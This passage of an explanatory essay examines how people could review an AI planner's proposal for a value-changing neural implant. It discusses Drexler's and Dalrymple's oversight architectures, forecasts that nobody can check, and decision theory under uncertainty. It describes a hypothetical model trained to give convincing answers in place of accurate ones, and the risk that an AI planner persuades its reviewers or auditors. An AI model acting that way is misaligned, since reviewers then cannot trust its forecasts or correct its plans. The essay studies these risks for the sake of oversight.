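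Christiano agreed with much of the post in his reply. He wrote that deferring to future people about how good their own lives are would bring back the manipulation problem, and that realistic futures are far too complicated for present-day people to judge. But he disagreed about how hard the necessary judgements are. He would ask a person in 2029 whether someone in 2030 was doing well, rather than judge it himself, after relying on a person in 2028 to confirm that 2029 was going well. Each person's judgement would be similar to the one people already make when they plan the next day and trust themselves to plan the one after. He found the process a little frightening, but no worse than the way people steer their lives now, and he was not very confident that people would become wise.

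His reply meets the objection if daily life stays ordinary. A woman in 2029 who eats normal food and sees her usual friends can probably judge whether 2030 looks all right for her. If the world changes so fast that she can't understand even the next year, she will be tempted to ask the people of 2030 how they like it, and Uesato's worry then applies to every link in the chain. Christiano therefore needs the AI to limit change in the delegates' lives while it competes with other systems outside, which is the first of the four assumptions. That assumption is more plausible for a few protected delegates than for everyone in a society that is changing its whole way of life.

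### Forecasts that nobody can check

No published experiment seems to have tested a chain of delegates. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* describes a closely related worry, using an imaginary model called Requiem. Its developers could reward it for accuracy only on forecasts that could be checked within about a month. They graded longer forecasts immediately, by how good they looked. Requiem could largely predict events many months away, but its training had taught it to give convincing answers to such questions instead.

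Ruth's AI could go wrong in the same way. Its developers can check its prediction of whom she will trust tomorrow by waiting a day and asking her. But her hundredth delegate may never exist, so they have no way to check predictions about that delegate, and a plausible answer would be rewarded as much as a true one. Using only one-day predictions, each built on the last, would help less than it seems to, because the developers would have tested the AI on people they could meet but would then rely on its predictions about people whose values and surroundings it had itself predicted.

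## Reviewing an AI plan for a world nobody has lived in

If nobody can check an AI system's forecasts about distant delegates, people alive today may have to judge an unfamiliar world themselves, before anyone builds it. Suppose a planner proposes an implant that would give the ten million adults in a country a sense that nobody has now. Two wearers in the same room would each feel the other's fear, pain or tiredness without looking or listening. Within a year or so, wearers would care much less about privacy. The planner forecasts that nine in ten adults would accept the implant if the government pays for it. A reviewer must approve the plan, reject it or send it back for changes.

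### Separating the planner from the people who choose

The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, has proposed a way to divide up such decisions, which he calls the open agency model. Discussions of AI risk often imagine a single agent that forms a plan and then carries it out. In Drexler's model, different systems do different jobs. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his restatement of the idea, describes roughly this sequence:

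1. Several AI models compete to propose plans.
2. Other models look for faults in the plans and explain the trade-offs.
3. People choose a plan, ask for changes or discard them all.
4. Specialised systems carry out the chosen plan as separate tasks, each with limited authority, time and money.
5. Monitoring systems report what happened, and people revise the plan.

The newsletter Import AI (2026) described this as a shift from single systems to an ecology of systems. An extremely capable model could fill any of the roles. Drexler expects safety to come from the arrangement, because the systems that criticise and monitor plans have different tasks from the ones that propose them, and nobody has to trust any single component. He points out that human institutions already work this way and have sent spacecraft to the Moon although nobody involved understood the whole project.

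Engineers can tell whether a spacecraft has reached the Moon, but two reviewers of the implant plan could accept every forecast and still disagree about whether the result would be a success.

An early reader of Drexler's proposal also pointed out that the planner learns little from a choice among finished plans. Picking the best of 1,024 plans conveys only ten bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the reviewer instead compared the plans in pairs, and the planner revised its proposals after each comparison, her 512 answers could convey up to 512 bits. Drexler's model allows this, since evaluation can guide revision. But each answer also gives the planner evidence about which descriptions she finds appealing.

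The software engineer David Dalrymple borrowed Drexler's term for a much more mathematical design, the Open Agency Architecture. Kolly and Segerie explain it in four steps in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*. First, people and AI systems build a formal model of the world and write down limits that any plan must respect. An AI system then searches for a strategy within the model, and software tries to prove that the strategy keeps to the limits. Next, people examine the strategy in other ways, such as trying to make it fail. Finally, narrow systems carry it out under time limits, so people can stop and start again.

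Before this design produces a plan, reviewers have to check the world model line by line and state their limits formally. Language models help them write the limits and search for situations in which every limit holds but people would still be unhappy. If several strategies pass, a bargaining procedure picks one using each stakeholder's expected utility. Kolly and Segerie note that nobody has settled who the stakeholders are, whether they include future people, or how much weight each should get.

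Most of the limits prohibit something, such as raising anyone's chance of dying. In Dalrymple's example, someone who knows nothing about music can still protect your hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels. A reviewer could set similar limits on surgical deaths from the implant or the strength of its signal without knowing what the new sense is like.

Dalrymple also wants to express most of the limits as protections for boundaries, including the boundary between a person and her surroundings. The shared sense crosses that boundary by design, so the plan would probably fail unless the reviewers wrote an exception for it. That may be the right result, because Dalrymple designed the architecture to get people through a dangerous period without catastrophe, and hoped to find limits that would keep them safe for a few weeks. He did not offer it as a way to choose how people should live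 for decades. The time limits would not help much either, because stopping the system that ran the programme would not restore the wearers' wish for privacy.

### Where the work stands in 2026

Nobody has used either design to review a plan like this one. Drexler's remains a general pattern, although he notes that AI systems with many components have become common. Dalrymple replaced his in 2024 with a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has £59 million in funding according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme set out to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that verify its output.

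The programme's aims have since changed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that it dropped its plan to fund specialised AI systems because general ones were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected. In 2026 it also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems, such as energy grids, and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, its new director, judges in the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. According to the show notes for The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple now thinks the worldwide coordination his architecture assumed is out of reach, and has turned to making AI systems wise.

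Ammann expects that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, people will have to concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions behind them. The revised programme is therefore developing tools that help people state their goals and find hidden assumptions. It also treats combining different people's preferences fairly as an open problem. For the implant, a proof might show that surgery would kill fewer than one wearer in 100,000, provided the world model is right, but no proof could show whether the specification should protect people's wish for privacy.

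### Sorting the effects

The reviewer can start by separating what she is able to evaluate from what she isn't.

| Kind of effect | In the implant plan | What the reviewer can use |
|---|---|---|
| Describable in present terms | Surgical deaths, earlier treatment of illness, fewer assaults, cost | Forecasts, trials and experience with other medical devices |
| Experiences nobody has had | Feeling a stranger's fear directly | Limits on the signal, and comparison with partly similar experiences |
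| Changes of value | Caring much less about privacy | Her own values, and evidence about what privacy protects |

The rows overlap. People want privacy partly for its own sake and partly because it protects them from blackmail, ridicule and the police. A wearer who no longer minds exposure can still lose her job when her employer senses that she is ill. The reviewer can describe that harm in present terms and count it against the plan, even if the wearer would dismiss it.

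She also needs to know whose values produced each score. Suppose that by today's values, present life is worth 10 per person and everything she can describe about the plan, including the loss of privacy, is worth 14. The planner might score the same effects at 19 by using the wearers' later values. The extra 5 points would come entirely from the implant making people mind exposure less. The young nobleman faced the same problem of how much such later values should count, and the reviewer should at least see both figures before she decides.

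### When the plan can be ranked

A reviewer using today's values cannot imagine what life with the new sense would be like, but still has to include its value, u. The plan is worth 14 + u, so it is better than present life, which is worth 10, whenever u is above −4.

If she knows that u lies between −3 and +3, the total lies between 11 and 17. Every possible total is above 10, so the plan is better, and she can decide without probabilities, like the guest with the durian. If u could lie anywhere between −20 and +20, the total could be anything from −6 to 34, and she can't tell from that range alone whether the plan is better.

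The reviewer can approve the plan without knowing how good the new experience might be, but she needs a reason to think it can't be very bad, even if the plan promises unimaginable joys. A range of possible values from −3 to +50 is much wider than one from −3 to +3, but it supports the plan at least as well.

If she treats every value in the wide range as equally likely, as Villiger did with Ann's durian, her result will depend on how she divides up the possibilities. The average of u over the whole range is 0, so the plan scores 14, with a 40 percent chance of being worse than present life. She gets the same average if she lists three equally likely reactions to the new sense, unpleasant (−20), neutral (0) and pleasant (+20). But if a colleague splits "unpleasant" into "frightening" and "exhausting" and treats all four reactions as equally likely, the average is (−20 − 20 + 0 + 20) ÷ 4 =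 −5. The plan then scores 9 and loses to present life, even though neither of them has learned anything about the implant.

She could follow the maximin rule and reject the plan because its worst total, −6, is below the 10 for present life. That comparison assumes present life will stay at 10, which is also a forecast. If the country faces an epidemic that the implant would help detect, refusing the plan could also turn out very badly.

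### What could justify the narrower range

The durian taster could set limits because she knew that durian was an edible fruit. The reviewer needs comparable facts about the implant.

The implant's design could provide some protection. If the signal can never be more uncomfortable than a crowded train, and each wearer can switch it off, no one has to put up with a horrible sensation for long. But the switch doesn't limit the harm that a change in values could cause, because it protects only people who want to use it. A wearer who stops caring about privacy may leave the implant on while her employer, her neighbours and the police learn things she would once have hidden.

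People who have had partly similar experiences could also help. Identical twins, ships' crews and nurses on psychiatric wards might be able to describe living close to other people's feelings, and members of communes could describe life with few secrets. None of them has the new sense, but if people in all these situations found the closeness tolerable, a value of −20 would look less likely.

A trial would provide better evidence. Suppose 200 volunteers wear the implant for two years and none of them is seriously harmed. This is encouraging, but even if the true rate of serious harm were 1.5 percent, a group of 200 would have no cases about one time in twenty. At that rate, 135,000 of nine million wearers would be seriously harmed.

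If the volunteers were scattered among ten million people, most would also rarely meet anyone else with the implant, so they could say little about a society in which nearly everyone has it. It would be better to recruit most of the adults in one small town. The researchers should then remove the implants for some months and ask the volunteers again, since approval from people still wearing them raises the same doubts as the vampires' approval. Even this would not show what happens when elections, courts and schools adapt to the implant, because the town would still depend on institutions designed for people without it.

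So a trial could support a narrow range of estimates for what the sense feels like to individuals, but a much wider range for how it affects a country.

### Possibilities missing from the list

All of these calculations assume that the reviewer has listed what might happen. Pettigrew's fine-graining response needs only a list of possible values and their probabilities, which seemed a reasonable requirement for deciding whether to try a new fruit. But a country full of people with a new sense could produce results that nobody has thought of.

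The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson discussed this problem in a 2021 book. *Awareness growth* occurs when a person thinks of possibilities she had not considered when she chose. She may divide an old possibility more finely, as the reviewer's colleague did with unpleasant sensations, or discover one that was missing altogether. For example, the reviewer might have considered illness, crime and loneliness but never thought that juries of wearers would convict whichever defendant felt most afraid.

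She can't list what she hasn't thought of, but she can be aware that her list is incomplete. One common model adds a *catchall*, a single entry for everything else. Suppose she values the results she can list at 14 on average, now including her best estimate of the new experience, and gives the catchall a probability of 0.2 and a value of c. If present life stays at 10, the plan wins when

0.8 × 14 + 0.2c > 10

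which means that c must be above −6. If she gives the catchall a probability of 0.4, c has to be above 4. The more she expects to be surprised, the better the surprises have to be.

The difficulty is finding a value for c. Steele and Stefánsson favour an inductive method, proposed by Simon Grant and John Quiggin, in which a person looks at how the unforeseen results of similar past decisions turned out. For the implant, she might look at contact lenses, mobile phones or leaded petrol, and each would suggest a different value. No group of past decisions is obviously the correct one to use, because no earlier device changed both what most of a population could sense and what it wanted.

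A forum essay on longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future are of particular moral importance, goes further and uses the term *determinative unawareness* for cases in which unknown possibilities determine whether an action does more good than harm. Its example is Lola, who is thinking of donating to a campaign for large-scale solar geoengineering. If she cares about everything that will ever happen, the climate over the next century is a small part of what is at stake. The donation's effects on wars, ecosystems and later technology could matter far more, and she probably can't name the most important effects.

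Lola can't assume that the unknown good and bad effects cancel out. The history of technology gives her a reason to expect unforeseen harms to be larger than unforeseen benefits. But people may notice objections to acting more readily than objections to doing nothing, so her list may already lean towards caution. She has no principled way to weigh these reasons against each other, and a small additional reason to donate would leave her just as undecided.

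Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend longtermism, reply that a decision can be rational given what a person is aware of, even if later discoveries would have changed it. They suggest using a catchall for possibilities the person is unaware of. According to the essay, they don't explain how to value the catchall, which was the whole difficulty.

The answer is persuasive about the far future, but it doesn't make every review hopeless. The essay treats unawareness as negligible when someone picks a present for an old friend, or aims only at short-term benefits for a particular group. A review of the implant would be closer to those cases than to Lola's if it covered the effects on volunteers over two years, but not if it covered the effects over two centuries. Unawareness also doesn't favour rejecting the plan, since nobody can list everything that might happen in a country without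 the implant either.

### Deferring to a planner that understands more

The reviewer might ask the planner to fill the gaps in her list. Whether she should trust its answers depends partly on whether she can understand them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of deferring to those who know much more than we do. He imagines a future in which perhaps ten million vastly expanded human minds, each running on a building full of computers, have spent a thousand years trying to understand the world. In *concrete deference*, we expect these minds to answer our questions in our terms. They would know which drugs cure which cancers, and perhaps which theory of well-being is true. In *sublime deference*, we expect them to think about things we can't conceive of and to have dropped some of our questions altogether. For example, people in 1500 might have expected us to have perfected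 exorcism, but most of us no longer think about how to do it.

Carlsmith thinks we should expect both, and warns against treating the second as more profound. Many of our concepts are good, and later knowledge won't overturn everything. He is writing about future humans, but the distinction also applies to the planner. If it forecasts that the implant will prevent 4,000 stroke deaths a year, the reviewer understands the claim and can check how accurate its earlier medical forecasts were. If it reports that privacy is a confused idea, like exorcism, and that wearers will have something better, it is asking her for sublime deference.

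She need not reject that claim outright, because some old ideas really were confused. But she can ask what follows from it in terms she already understands. People who gave up on exorcism could see that patients did better with other treatment. The planner should likewise be able to forecast whether wearers will be blackmailed, whether they will still criticise the government, and whether they will finish work that others mocked at the start. Good forecasts would give her a reason to take the new idea seriously. If the planner can defend it only in terms that she would need the implant to understand, she has no more to go on than the woman whose vampire friends couldn't explain themselves.

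### Choosing for a country

Someone deciding about durian, parenthood or vampirism could ask people who had already tried it, but nobody can say what the implant is like before it has been trialled. The planner could predict what future wearers would say, but this would still be a forecast, even if it were written as an interview. The reviewer should give it no more weight than the planner's record on similar forecasts justifies.

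The reviewer also decides for other people, as Lizzy's parents do, but these are millions of strangers who can speak for themselves and disagree. A plan can have an acceptable average value and still be terrible for some of them. Suppose the new sense is worth 0 to 95 percent of people and −60 to the other 5 percent, who can't bear it. The average is 0.05 × (−60) = −3, which is within the narrow range, so the plan still scores 11 against 10 for present life. A reviewer who thinks it wrong to impose such suffering on a minority needs a floor for each person, not just for the average.

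People can freely decline a device only if they can still work, go to school and be believed in court without it. A person who refuses the implant doesn't keep her present life, because she will live among people who sense one another and can't sense her. Employers may prefer staff whose moods they can feel, and jurors may distrust a witness whose feelings they can't sense. If her life falls from 10 to 6 as a result, the reviewer can describe that loss and should count it.

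### A planner that chooses the plan and describes it

Someone who reads about durian in a guidebook is fairly safe from manipulation by its author, who didn't design the fruit to please her. The AI planner, by contrast, selects the implant from many possible plans and decides what to tell the reviewer about it.

Selection alone can make a plan look better than it is. Suppose the planner considers 25 plans, each truly worth 10, the same as present life, and the reviewer's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 2. On average, her top-rated plan will score about 14, because the highest of 25 scores usually includes a large error in its favour. With 1,000 plans, the top score will average about 16.5. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The implant's 4-point advantage over present life could therefore come entirely from selection, even if the planner is honest.

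She can correct for this by asking reviewers who took no part in the selection to score the winning plan again. If their errors are independent of hers, their average will be close to 10. This won't work if all the reviewers make the same mistake, such as underestimating harms that build up slowly, and the search has found a plan that scores well because of it.

The description of the plan is a further problem, because AI can be more persuasive than expert humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, that compared AI systems with human persuaders. In the main experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. AI moved ratings 4.6 points further than experienced debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and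 prepared for about eight hours. All of these debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

The effect extended to donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

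The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had been coached on its methods. Participants were poor at noticing false claims, which were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable.

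Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that a misaligned AI could sway the people who audit it, but they didn't test auditors. Their participants were paid volunteers who talked for about 15 minutes, without colleagues, reference books or responsibility for the outcome. A review panel with a staff and several months would probably do better. Still, the results suggest some sensible rules. The planner could submit a short written case with a fixed number of claims, and other people would check each one. The panel could wait several months after the last presentation before voting.

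Drexler would add rival AI systems that argue against the plan. These critics should make omissions harder to hide, but if people are swayed by the number of claims, a second fluent system might only double what the reviewer has to read. The critics would need the same length limits as the planner, and some should come from different developers so that they are less likely to share its blind spots.

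### Whether a reviewer can still judge rationally

A reviewer has a good case for thinking she can rationally approve the plan. She only needs to know whether the new sense could be bad enough to cancel the advantages she can describe, and she can gather evidence about that without knowing what the sense is like. Doctors and regulators already approve treatments whose rarest effects they don't know. And if uncertainty made approval irrational, it would make rejection irrational too, as Paul says of deciding against parenthood.

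Unlike Mary, who could only leave her room or stay in it, the reviewer can also ask for a different plan. She can request a version that provides the shared sense without weakening people's wish for privacy, or one that transmits only signs of illness. She can ask that the plan be tried in one town before one country, and that the implants stop working after two years unless the wearer renews them. If the planner reports that the benefits disappear when people still care about privacy, she learns that the plan works by changing what people want, which she can judge by her present values.

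The case against her starts with the evidence for the floor. Most of it comes from the planner until a trial is run, and much of it then comes from people whose values the implant has altered. Her list of possibilities is also incomplete, and she can make the catchall for unlisted ones favour either side by choosing different past inventions to compare. She may therefore follow every rule of rational choice and still reach a verdict that depends on an arbitrary number.

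She also can't count on correcting a mistake later. Two years after the town's trial begins, the residents will vote on whether to continue, and by then they will mind exposure less. If the next stage covers a region, some of its officials and journalists will be wearers too. Each stage may look safe to the people who approve it, while fewer and fewer of them would notice the loss that worried the first reviewer. Removing the implants before each vote would help only if the wearers' old values came back.

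This second case is convincing against the plan as proposed. A permanent change to nine million people's senses and values would need a floor that no available evidence could support, so the reviewer has no sound basis for approving it. The case is much weaker against a trial in one town, using a version of the implant that doesn't alter the wish for privacy. The volunteers could compare their lives before, during and after the trial by values the implant was not designed to change, and most of the country would stay the same.

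If the implant would be worth 4 points more than present life to each person, everyone outside the town misses that benefit while the trial runs, and some of them will die of strokes that the implant would have caught. The reviewer can estimate the number of these deaths, which she can't do for the harms she is trying to avoid. She could prevent some of them by approving an ordinary stroke monitor at once, since it would catch many of the same strokes without giving anyone a new sense.
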